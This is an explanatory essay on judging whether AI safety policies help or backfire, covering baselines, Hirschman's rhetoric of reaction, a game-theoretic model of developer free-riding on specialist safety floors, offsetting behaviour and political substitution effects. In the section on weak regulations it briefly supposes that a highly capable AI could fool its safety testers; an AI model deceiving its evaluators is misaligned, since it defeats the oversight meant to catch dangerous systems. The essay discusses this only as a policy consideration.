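# How to tell whether an AI governance policy helps or backfires

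## What it means for a policy to help or to backfire

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and promises that governments and companies use to try to limit the harm from artificial intelligence while keeping its benefits. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the 2024 total, and enacted almost 150 of them, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for legislators.

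A law meant to make AI safer may not do so. If companies already do what the law requires, it changes nothing. Companies may also respond in ways that add new dangers. A policy backfires when it leaves the outcome its makers wanted to improve worse than it would have been under the alternative. To tell whether a policy has backfired, we need to know what it does, which outcome counts, and what the alternative was.

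### The main kinds of AI policy

A safety standard sets out how developers must build, test or guard an AI system before people may use it. These standards include licences, compulsory tests before release and limits on a model's capabilities.

A disclosure rule leaves those choices to the company but requires it to publish or report certain facts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in September and December 2025, are mostly disclosure rules. Both apply to large "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and handle dangers from their models, and must report critical safety incidents. They face civil penalties if they don't comply.

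Export controls restrict what companies may sell abroad. In AI they mostly concern advanced chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them and few firms can make them. A pause stops some kind of AI development for a set time or until developers meet a condition, and a ban has no end date. One company can pause alone, one country can impose a pause on its industry, or several countries can agree to pause together.

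Voluntary commitments have no legal force. Examples include companies' promises to test their models and the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) lists the framework as non-binding and rules from China and the European Union as binding.

These policies also differ in when they act. Compulsory testing is meant to prevent harm, while incident reporting responds to it. Curl and Rozenshtein see prevention as more valuable when a harm is hard to undo, but they point out that lawmakers must predict the harm to prevent it, and that a rule based on that prediction can easily cover too much.

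### Net effect, baseline and counterfactual

The net effect of a policy on an outcome is the expected outcome with the policy minus the expected outcome under a stated baseline:

net effect = E[outcome | policy] − E[outcome | baseline]

The letter E stands for expected value, the average of all possible results weighted by their probabilities. The baseline is the alternative an analyst chooses to compare the policy with, such as no rule at all. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the policy, which analysts can only estimate because nobody observes it. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, gives this as a reason why an evaluation must work out how much of the observed change the policy caused, as well as track results.

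An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. A country is considering a testing rule for general-purpose models, which have many uses and which other companies adapt for particular products. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have to pass a government test. If the testing rule fails in parliament, a disclosure rule will probably pass instead, and developers will have to publish the results of their own tests. Suppose analysts expect the following:

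| Expected result | No rule | Disclosure rule | Testing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents, years 1–3 | 40 | 24 | 30 |
| Serious accidents, years 1–10 | 150 | 110 | 165 |
| Cases of serious misuse, years 1–3 | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| Market share of the three largest developers, year 3 | 60% | 62% | 75% |
| Average delay of a new product | none | 1 month | 6 months |

Over three years, there are 30 accidents under the testing rule, ten fewer than with no rule (40) and six more than under the disclosure rule (24). A minister who says the testing rule prevents accidents and an opponent who says it causes them could therefore both be right, because they are using different baselines.

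Over ten years, the testing rule does worse than even having no rule, with 15 more accidents. This happens because the official certificate satisfies customers, so developers gradually drop their own tests, while the official test goes out of date. An evaluation after three years would have recorded a success.

Whether a policy helps also depends on which outcome is measured. The testing rule leaves misuse unchanged compared with no rule, and reduces it slightly compared with the disclosure rule, under which published test results show attackers where a model is weak. It also concentrates the market, because small developers cannot afford the test, and delays products, which is a loss to everyone who would have used them sooner. Nobody can combine these effects into an overall judgment without first deciding how many prevented accidents would justify a six-month delay.

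The entries are averages over possible outcomes. The 30 accidents, for example, could average an 80% chance of 25 and a 20% chance of 50 (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 50 = 30). Against a baseline of 40, the testing rule would then be a good bet over three years but have a 20% chance of backfiring. So a bad result does not prove that the decision was foolish when lawmakers made it.

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's guidance on analysing regulations, federal agencies should describe the world without the proposed rule as a baseline, and consider several baselines where more than one is reasonable. The Office of Management and Budget replaced that version in 2023 and reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

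In practice people often compare a policy with an ideal instead. Critics of biased algorithms in hiring or criminal sentencing may be comparing them with unbiased decisions. But if a law restricts the algorithm, a person will probably make the decision, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that people are biased too. The right baseline for such a law is the record of human decision-makers. Baselines can also change over time. A US executive order of October 2023 imposed binding reporting requirements on AI, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The same state reporting law adds more when there are no federal reporting requirements than when there are.

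### Works, does nothing, costs too much, backfires

People who say that a policy "doesn't work" can mean that it had no effect on the problem it targets, that it achieved its aim but imposed burdens that outweighed the benefit, or that it made the problem worse. These failures call for different remedies. A policy without effect may need better enforcement, and an overly burdensome one may need a less burdensome design, but stricter enforcement of a policy that backfires will usually do more damage.

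The evidence differs too. The UK Government separates impact evaluation, which is meant to answer "What difference has an intervention made?", from value-for-money evaluation, which is meant to judge whether the intervention is a good use of resources. An impact evaluation can show that a policy works, does nothing or backfires, but not whether its benefits justify what people gave up, because that depends on how people value what they gave up. Two analysts could agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about the testing rule if one cares more about delayed medicines and the other about accidents.

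A study can miss a real effect, especially if accidents are rare, so concluding that a policy does nothing takes some care. Calling a result a backfire requires a stated aim. The 15-percentage-point rise in the three largest developers' market share is a backfire if lawmakers adopt the testing rule to curb the power of large developers, but a harmful side effect if they adopt it to prevent accidents.

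### Unintended consequences, and the habit of predicting them

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 article by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the classic account of why deliberate action has unintended results. The first cause Merton gives is ignorance, because people have to act before they know enough, and learning more takes time and effort they need for other things. Another is error, especially the assumption that what worked before will work again. People may also want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may act because they feel bound by their basic values, whatever the consequences.

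The last cause in the article is a prediction that changes what it predicts. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate and the masses grow more miserable. The forecast encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process. Similarly, if a warning about AI leads companies to take precautions and no disaster follows, the warning will look exaggerated and the precautions wasteful, unless somebody estimates what would have happened without the precautions. Merton also cautioned that unforeseen consequences are not necessarily undesirable.

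In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) asked why people so often say that reforms backfire. He traced the arguments that opponents had used against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state, and found three recurring ones. The perversity thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing that matters. According to the jeopardy thesis, the reform may be feasible and even desirable, but it endangers some earlier achievement.

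These correspond fairly well to the verdicts above: perversity is backfire, futility is no effect, and jeopardy is one form of excessive cost. Hirschman noticed that perversity and futility are hard to argue at the same time, so different critics usually make the two arguments. This is a useful check on debates about AI, because the same export control cannot both leave a rival's chip industry untouched and strengthen it.

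Hirschman's main point was a warning that these are stock arguments, which people can make against any reform without looking at the facts. Any group out of power will use them, not just conservatives. In the book that grew out of the lecture, Hirschman also described reformers' stock arguments, such as the claim that any delay will bring disaster. Both kinds of argument are common in the debate over AI.

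Some of Hirschman's cases show that a careless claim of backfire can lead to harmful policy or obscure a policy's benefits. Critics of the English Poor Laws held that relief for the poor produced more poverty. In 1834 Parliament accepted the argument and made the workhouse the sole form of relief, with conditions harsh enough to deter people from asking for it. The workhouses were so cruel that they discredited the argument for decades. In Colombia, most local accounts held that a 1936 land reform had only led landowners to evict their tenants. Hirschman went through the historical record and found that the law had accomplished several useful things.

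Hirschman thought policies backfire much less often than people claim. Usually, a side effect cancels only part of the benefit. Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers careless, but this is unlikely to raise total deaths. If belts save 100 lives and carelessness causes 20 extra deaths, the policy still saves 80 lives. It backfires only if carelessness causes more than 100 extra deaths. Anyone who predicts a backfire therefore has to show that the side effect is larger than the direct effect, not just that it exists.

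Hirschman's argument rests on examples, not a count of cases, and on the reasoning that governments make policy repeatedly and in small steps, so they tend to notice perverse effects and correct them. This is plausible for seat belts and unemployment benefits, but less so for policies that a government tries only once or whose results take ten years to appear, and several AI policies are like that.

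### Risk and deep uncertainty

The table above gave every outcome a number. When such numbers have a sound basis, analysts call this risk. An insurer does not know which drivers will crash next year, but knows roughly how many will. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, where nobody can calculate the odds.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following: how the system works, how probable its possible states are, and how to value the outcomes. In the example, analysts would dispute whether testing prevents accidents at all, where the 80% and the 20% came from, and which rows of the table matter.

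AI produces disagreements of all these kinds, partly because it changes so quickly. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. A model's overall error falls fairly predictably with scale, but the particular abilities it gains are not so predictable. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and OpenAI's o3 soon solved over 25%. By the time a rule applies, models may be very different from the ones lawmakers designed it for.

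There are also few past cases to learn from. Colorado enacted its law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, but it had still not taken effect when Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March 2026. There are no accident statistics for the catastrophes that SB 53 is supposed to prevent. Analysts can't simply extrapolate from small failures to large ones, because many products run on the same few general-purpose models and a single defect can appear in all of them at once. Kolt and colleagues expect failures to spread further as companies connect AI to infrastructure such as power and water.

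Regulated companies, too, study the rules and adapt to them. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that compliance can rise while companies move the harm somewhere less visible, for instance by splitting a product into parts that each fall below a legal threshold. Paz reasons from the general theory of complex systems, so the paper is better evidence that this can happen than that it often does. That possibility still means that behaviour measured before a rule takes effect may be a poor guide to behaviour under it.

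Finally, experts disagree about what the danger is. Some treat AI as an important kind of product whose defects ordinary regulation can address, while others think it will transform society and bring unprecedented risks. The first group could see only drawbacks in a pause on AI development, while the second could think the benefits easily outweigh them. More data on existing products would not resolve this disagreement. Even people who agree on the harm may disagree on how to measure it. For example, researchers have proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with each other.

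Deep uncertainty sharpens the conflict between acting early and waiting for proof, and it has prompted methods such as robust decision making, which looks for policies that do acceptably across many possible futures. But not every question about an AI policy is deeply uncertain. A regulator can count how many companies file their safety reports and measure how many months a compulsory test adds to a release. In the invented example, the delay of new products is fairly straightforward to estimate. The number of accidents over ten years is much harder to estimate, and the case for the testing rule depends mainly on that number.

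## How companies' responses to a safety rule can reverse its effect

A company that must obey a safety rule will usually look for the cheapest way to comply, and its suppliers and competitors may adjust as well. These responses can reduce the rule's benefit. If the harm they cause exceeds that benefit, the rule backfires even though every company complies.

Companies' responses can reverse the effect of an AI safety rule because several companies usually contribute to each product. Benjamin Laufer, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, gives an example in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* A large developer trains a general-purpose model and builds in safeguards. A medical software company then adapts the model to summarise doctors' notes and tests it on clinical cases. The developer cannot foresee every clinical use, and the software company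 has difficulty finding weaknesses that its product inherited from the original model.

Lawmakers have to decide which of the two companies to regulate. Laufer thinks a duty on one company changes what the other does, so asking which single company is best placed to prevent the harm, as policy debates often do, misses the point. If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and suppliers had no duties, suppliers might relax their own checks.

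### A game between a developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, turn this idea into a game with two players. One is the developer of a general-purpose model and the other is a specialist company that adapts it for a particular market. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
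2. The developer invests in the model's performance and safety, bringing them to levels α₀ and β₀.
3. The specialist adds to both, bringing them to α₁ and β₁. It cannot lower either.
4. The product earns revenue, which depends on its final performance and safety. The developer receives a share δ and the specialist receives the rest.

Either company can stay out, in which case both get nothing. "Safety" here means investment that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as filters or training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Each company maximises its payoff, which is its share of the revenue minus its own costs:

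developer's payoff = δ · r(α₁, β₁) − φ₀(α₀, β₀)

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ) · r(α₁, β₁) − φ₁(α₁ − α₀, β₁ − β₀)

Here r is the revenue, and φ₀ and φ₁ are the two companies' costs. The developer moves first, so it predicts how the specialist would respond to each possible starting level and chooses the level that suits it best.

In the paper's basic case, the companies split the revenue equally, and each unit of performance or safety earns 1. The cost of an investment is its square, so each further unit costs more than the last. The payoffs become:

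developer's payoff = 0.5(α₁ + β₁) − α₀² − β₀²

specialist's payoff = 0.5(α₁ + β₁) − (α₁ − α₀)² − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, a specialist that adds an amount x of safety earns 0.5x from it and pays x². The difference is largest at x = 0.25. The developer faces the same calculation, so each company adds 0.25 and the product's safety level reaches 0.5. Performance also reaches 0.5. Each company's payoff is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) − 0.25² − 0.25² = 0.375.

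Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.45 for the specialist alone, which is below the product's current safety of 0.5. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.45 whatever its starting point. If the developer invests nothing in safety, final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The developer loses 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 in revenue but saves its entire safety cost of 0.25² = 0.0625, so its payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.4125.

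The specialist has to add 0.45 by itself, and its payoff falls to 0.21, which is still better than staying out. The specialist adds 0.2 more safety than before, but the developer adds 0.25 less, so the product is less safe than with no rule.

The rule backfires for floors between 0.375 and 0.5. Performance is worth 0.1875 to the developer after costs. If the developer invests nothing in safety and the specialist just meets a floor of θ, the developer's payoff is 0.1875 + 0.5θ. This exceeds 0.375, its payoff from carrying on as before, when θ is above 0.375, so a lower floor doesn't change what it does. With a floor of 0.5 or more, the product is at least as safe as it was without regulation.

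The lowest floors in that range reduce safety the most. A floor just above 0.375 cuts it by almost a quarter, while a floor of 0.49 cuts it by 2%.

The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
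| Specialist 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4125 | 0.21 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.4875 | 0.1275 |
| Developer 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.365 | 0.425 |
| Developer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

A floor of 0.6 on the specialist improves safety, but the developer still contributes nothing. A floor of 0.35 on the developer makes the product equally safe at a much lower total cost, because two moderate investments are cheaper than one large one.

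### Why the result is general

The backfire does not depend on these particular numbers. Suppose the specialist's floor is slightly below the safety the product would have had anyway. If the developer cuts back on safety and leaves the specialist to comply, final safety hardly changes, so the developer loses little revenue and saves much more on safety spending. The developer therefore always has an incentive to cut back when the floor is close enough to the unregulated level.

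Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires in every game with quadratic costs where both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. To guarantee such investment, they limit how much work on safety can raise the cost of work on performance. If c_αα and c_ββ are the cost coefficients of performance and safety, c_αβ is the interaction between them, and r_α and r_β are the revenue from a unit of each, the condition for each company is:

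c_αβ < min(√(c_αα · c_ββ), c_αα · r_β / r_α, c_ββ · r_α / r_β)

The condition covers cases where safety work makes performance cheaper, doesn't change its cost, or makes it somewhat more expensive. If safety work raises the cost of performance beyond the condition's limit, a company may put all its money into performance. If neither company would have invested in safety without a floor, the floor can't reduce their safety investment.

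The size of the harmful range depends on how the companies divide the revenue. With the basic case otherwise unchanged, a developer that receives 20% of the revenue will cut back only for floors between 0.45 and 0.5. If it receives 80%, the range is 0.3 to 0.5, because the developer was investing more to begin with and could save more by cutting back. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies negotiate their shares after hearing about the rule. They simulated 49,686 games under three theories of bargaining and found that some rules backfired under each.

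### Floors for the developer, and for both companies

A floor for the developer alone does not backfire in this game. The developer can free-ride only by investing less than before and relying on someone else's legal duty to fill the gap. In the basic case, a floor of 0.25 or less changes nothing, because the developer would invest 0.25 anyway. A higher floor forces it to invest more, and the specialist still adds its usual 0.25.

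Floors for both companies can do better still. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the finished product, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.4375. Both companies gain from having fewer choices because neither could trust the other to invest this much voluntarily.

Suppose the developer and the specialist had agreed privately to add 0.5 each. Once the developer has invested its 0.5, the specialist earns 0.4375 by keeping the promise and 0.5 by breaking it and adding only 0.25. If the specialist breaks the promise, the developer gets 0.3125, less than it would have without an agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it does not invest the 0.5. Economists call a rule that solves this problem by letting each company rely on the other's contribution a commitment device.

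Regulating both companies is not enough by itself. If the specialist's floor is 0.45 and the developer's is 0.1, the developer still profits from cutting back to 0.1, and final safety still falls to 0.45. Raising the developer's floor to 0.2 would remove its incentive to cut back.

An early preprint of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers the commitment effect as a possible reason why companies sometimes ask for regulation. The table also suggests a less flattering reason, which is that the developer does better when only the specialist has a floor, set at 0.6, than when both have the floors that double safety. A developer's support for a rule on its customers is therefore weak evidence that the rule is good for safety.

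### How much weight the model can bear

Since the first preprint, the results have become more general and the claims about them more cautious. The March 2025 preprint proved the backfiring result for a game with safety only, and relied on simulations when it added performance. By June 2025, Laufer and colleagues had proved it for the game with both. The version published in *PNAS* in July 2026 has the same game and theorems, but describes them as showing what can happen, not as policy advice. It also states that the harmful range can be narrow and that the loss of safety was modest in the simulations with bargaining.

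The published theorem appears to contain a misprint. Its formula puts the harmful floor just below β₀, the safety of the developer's unregulated model. In the basic case that would be just under 0.25, where the developer gains nothing by cutting back. The March preprint puts the floor just below β₁, the safety of the finished product, which matches the calculation above.

A more serious limit is the assumption that customers will pay for safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) recounts that car makers in the 1950s did not think they would. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 and campaigned on safety, but gained no advantage over its competitors. If safety earned a fifth as much in the basic case, the unregulated product would have a safety level of 0.1, and the harmful range would shrink to floors between 0.075 and 0.1, which is lower than almost any floor worth passing.

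A regulator who never sets a floor below current practice can still cause this problem, because practice changes. Suppose a regulator sets a floor of 0.6 for specialists when products would otherwise reach 0.5, and customers later come to value safety more, so that unregulated products would reach 0.7. The harmful range is now 0.525 to 0.7. The old floor falls inside it and holds safety at 0.6, even though the rule hasn't changed and every specialist complies with it.

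The game also has only one developer. Laufer and colleagues point out that competition between developers could weaken the effect, because specialists would prefer a supplier that had already done much of the safety work. In reality, a specialist can also make a model less safe while adapting it, especially if the specialist can download and alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The game assumes this can't happen, so it may understate the case for regulating specialists.

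*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a rival model in which minimum standards do not backfire. One developer decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with several specialist companies over the fee each will pay to use its AI. The specialists, who compete for customers, then do further safety training and choose how much to sell. Accidents cost them money, and more training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. In this market, minimum standards raise safety investment whether they apply to the developer or to the specialists.

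Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using simple cost functions and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargaining may also be important. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fee after investing, so it can charge for work that saves its customers money. In the earlier game, the companies fix their shares before investing, so a developer keeps the same share even if it leaves the work to the specialist. If this is right, the form of actual contracts matters a great deal, because a developer that can charge more for a safer model has less reason to free-ride.

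In Tsoy's model, the developer may still invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Strict standards also reduce profits, which could slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The model covers fairly minor errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks.

Neither model measures the effect of an actual law, and many current laws do not resemble the dangerous case. The disclosure laws of California and New York impose duties on developers, and Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act covers both developers and the companies that build applications. The warning applies more directly to a regulator of a single sector, such as health or finance, that can set standards for companies in that sector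 but has no power over the developers that supply them.

Laufer and colleagues' closest real example comes from parcel delivery. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving Amazon delivery contractors and reported that Amazon's strict policies had put pressure on those firms. Amazon denies liability and argues that the contractor is responsible. The case shows that a large company can point to someone else's legal duty when things go wrong. A claim of backfire would also need evidence that Amazon would have taken more care if the contractors had had no such duty, which the case doesn't provide.

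### How to detect free-riding

In the basic case, an inspector who looked only at specialists would wrongly conclude that the rule was working, because all of them comply and each has increased its safety work from 0.25 to 0.45. To detect the problem, someone has to test the developer's model before specialists adapt it, and compare the results from before and after the rule takes effect. Free-riding would show up as higher safety spending by specialists together with a starting model that is weaker, or that improves more slowly than it would have without the rule.

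Evaluators can also check the safety of finished products. If the rule backfires, products that used to be safer than the legal minimum will drop to it. A successful rule also leaves products at the minimum when it forces the worst ones to improve, so an evaluator needs to know how safe the same products were before the rule.

A safety rule can also lower safety in sectors it does not cover. Laufer and colleagues prove their theorems for one specialist, but their formulas allow several. Suppose a developer supplies three sectors, each with the numbers of the basic case. Because it earns revenue from all three, it invests 0.75 in safety, and each specialist adds 0.25 to reach 1.0. If a regulator then sets a floor of 0.9 for one sector only, the developer cuts its investment to 0.5. Safety falls to 0.9 in the regulated sector and to 0.75 in the other two.

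With a floor of 1.1, the regulated sector becomes safer than before, but safety in the other sectors still falls to 0.75. An evaluator who looked only at the regulated sector would conclude that the rule worked. Using the other sectors as a comparison would be even more misleading, because the evaluator would count the whole gap as a benefit of the rule, when part of it came from the rule making those sectors less safe.

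### Offsetting behaviour

People may also respond to a safeguard by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known version of this argument in his 1975 article *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. By then, US law required seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully, and estimated that this and related effects had cancelled virtually all of the benefit. In the data over time, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased.

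The claim is that the policy had no effect on total deaths but backfired for pedestrians. The distinction matters because the people who choose to take more risk may not be the ones who suffer from it.

Later evidence does not support the idea that more careless driving fully offsets the benefit of seat belts. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on belt use across US states, which had adopted their laws at different times. They found no significant evidence that wearing belts made people drive more carelessly. They also found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by considerably less than the US road safety agency had estimated.

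It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Careless drivers risk their own lives, which limits how careless they are likely to become. A company that relaxes its checks on an AI system saves money, and the risk may fall mainly on its customers or strangers.

Even a moderate drop in checking can reverse a safety rule's benefit. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that makes 10 errors in every 1,000 summaries. Doctors review all the summaries and catch 80% of the errors, so 2 get through. A new safety standard then halves the system's errors to 5. Because the hospital trusts the certified system, it has doctors review only half of the summaries, chosen at random. They catch 2 of the 5 errors, and 3 get through, which is one more than before the standard. To let fewer errors through than before, the hospital would have to review more than 75% of the summaries.

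Here, as with the invented testing rule in the first section, the new protection replaces an old one instead of adding to it.

To detect an offset, an evaluator has to record how people use the system as well as how it performs in tests. In the hospital, this means recording the share of summaries that doctors review, the time they spend on each, and the errors that reach patients. Less review can be a benefit of the standard, because if the system is safer, some of the doctors' time may be better spent elsewhere. The rule has backfired on patient safety only if more errors reach patients than would have without it.

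Harm to people who don't use an AI system is worth counting separately, as pedestrian deaths were in the debate over seat belts. For example, a safeguard that protects a chatbot's users might encourage a company to let the chatbot message people who never agreed to use it.

### Burdens that fall only on careful companies

Some rules penalise a company for trying to be safe. Laufer and colleagues give an example from the early internet, when CompuServe and Prodigy both ran online services where users posted messages. Prodigy hired people to moderate the messages, but CompuServe did not moderate them. When defamatory posts appeared on both services, one court held in 1991 that CompuServe was not liable, and another held in 1995 that Prodigy was, because it had moderated.

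After the Prodigy ruling, other companies had reason to think they would be safer in court if they didn't moderate. Congress passed Section 230, which shields online services from this kind of liability, partly because it feared that companies would respond that way. Laufer and colleagues present the case as similar to their model, but the companies in their model rely on another company's legal duty, whereas the Prodigy ruling discouraged moderation by increasing the legal risk for companies that did it. The case is also better evidence of the incentive than of its effects, because Congress acted the year after the ruling, before there was much time to see whether services would stop moderating.

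A rule that requires companies to report the dangerous abilities they find in their AI models could discourage them from looking, if reporting leads to bad publicity or legal trouble. Requiring every developer to run the same tests would largely avoid this.

Voluntary commitments are another way to burden only careful companies. A company that promises to delay a model until it has passed certain tests may lose customers to one that made no such promise. To see when such a promise would backfire, suppose a careful company handles 60% of all AI use and causes 2 harmful incidents per million uses, while its competitors handle the other 40% and cause 6 per million. The average across all uses is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 incidents per million.

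The careful company then adopts stricter tests, which halve its rate to 1 but delay its products. If its share of use falls to 50%, the average is 3.5, a slight improvement, but if its share falls to 40%, the average rises to 4.0. The break-even share is 48%, so the commitment backfires if the company loses more than 12 percentage points of the market, even though its own products are twice as safe. The calculation assumes that total use stays the same and that competitors do not change their behaviour. The commitment does much better than this if competitors copy the tests to win over worried customers, and worse if they become less careful to take advantage of the delay.

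Governments can also put one company at a disadvantage, sometimes by accident. In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights for anyone to download.

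The two events revived the debate over whether safeguards give foreign rivals an advantage, as Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East, but they don't settle it. The order shows that a rule for one company can take its products off the market while its competitors' products remain. However, Moonshot may well have released its model at the same time anyway, and we can't tell from the sequence of events how many of Anthropic's users switched to it or whether switching made them less safe.

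Usage records could answer part of that question. If the burden was pushing people towards less careful companies, use of those companies' models would have jumped when Anthropic withdrew its models and fallen at least partly when it restored them. An evaluator would then need the incident rate for the whole market, weighted by how much people use each model, because figures from the restricted company alone would leave out any harm that had moved to its competitors.

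## How a policy changes the politics that follow it

Voters, lobbyists and officials also respond to a safety rule, and their responses help decide which laws come next. A weak law may make a stronger one easier or harder to pass. Officials may use a law's powers for purposes other than safety, and established companies may shape its details to keep rivals out. The campaign for the law may also provoke a backlash.

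### Stepping stone or substitute

Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, asks how much weak regulations would reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, and expects weak regulations to do little by themselves. For example, mandatory safety tests might well miss the worst dangers, because an AI capable of killing everyone could probably also fool its testers.

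Light rules could still make stronger ones possible. A government cannot enforce a ban unless it knows who can build advanced AI, so it needs some way to monitor developers or their chips. Published test results and legal protection for whistleblowers make alarming behaviour more likely to come to light, which might persuade governments to act. Passing one law may also make politicians more comfortable with passing another.

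Politicians may instead feel that they have already dealt with AI, and advocates may spend time on a weak law that they could have spent on a strong one. Dickens points out that supporting a weak law sometimes takes almost nothing away from a stronger one. People who endorsed California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act were not passing up a stronger bill, because neither was competing with one. Particular rules also have their own risks. For example, if companies must follow the safety frameworks they publish, they may publish ones that commit them to nothing. Dickens concludes that weak rules are good and strong ones much better, but calls the arguments for this view "far from definitive".

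Arbel is more confident that mild measures lead to stronger ones. Tax credits for safety research would help developers work out good tests and practices. Lawmakers could later make these compulsory, and courts could use them to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. Arbel's precedent is Volvo, which made three-point seat belts standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. That doesn't show that Volvo's decision helped bring about the law. Dickens raises the same problem with weak laws that came before strong ones, since a shift in public attitudes could have caused both.

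Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who hears about the small measure. In six experiments published in 2019, researchers asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. In one, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when they could also choose a "nudge" that signed households up for renewable electricity by default. In another, the nudge cut support from 45% to 26%, but a nudge about pensions made no difference, which suggests that people saw the green nudge as a substitute for the tax. The researchers also tested graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Support for the tax was 76% among those asked about it first and 59% among those asked about the nudge first.

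The effect largely disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve. With that explanation, 72% of people supported the tax, compared with 60% of people who heard about the nudge without the explanation. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

A later study, *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025), found no such effect. About 1,200 people in Iran and Australia rated different mixes of climate measures, and those who saw mostly or only lifestyle changes supported government policies as strongly as the other participants. The results may be compatible, because the 2019 participants decided whether to adopt a small measure, while the 2025 participants only rated measures and then answered questions about policy. A legislature considering a weak AI bill is more like the 2019 participants,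 because it also decides whether to adopt a measure.

Companies can take advantage of this effect. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) found that modest voluntary programmes by companies made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict environmental laws. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. Most leading AI developers already publish safety frameworks, so their industry is close to that condition. But all these experiments concern policies outside AI and measure opinions shortly after people read about the policies, so they don't show what a legislature will do five years after passing a weak law.

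The danger also depends on how likely the strong law was in the first place. Suppose a weak law would prevent 5 serious accidents and a strong one 50. If the strong law has a 40% chance of passing when there is no weak law, it prevents 0.4 × 50 = 20 accidents on average. If the weak law passes first and leaves the strong one with a chance p, the average is:

accidents prevented = 50p + 5(1 − p)

This equals 20 when p is one third, so the weak law backfires if it lowers the strong law's chances by more than about 7 percentage points. But if the strong law had only a 10% chance to begin with, it would have prevented 5 accidents on average, and the weak law prevents that many even if it rules out the strong one.

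Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, finds it puzzling that writers who want rules against catastrophic AI risks so often oppose the actual bills. Supporting the available bill, as Salib favors, makes sense where a stronger one has little chance of passing. Arbel thought this was the situation in Washington in April 2026, when there was little support for compulsory rules of any kind. After a serious accident, a strong law might become feasible, and settling for a weak one would then mean giving up more.

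### Powers used for another purpose

The powers a law gives officials can outlast the campaign that won them. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments have little incentive to use such powers against extinction risk, because most of the harm would fall outside their borders or after the next election. They have stronger incentives to compete militarily and protect well-organised groups. Tabarrok therefore expects regulation to hold back useful civilian AI while the most dangerous military uses continue.

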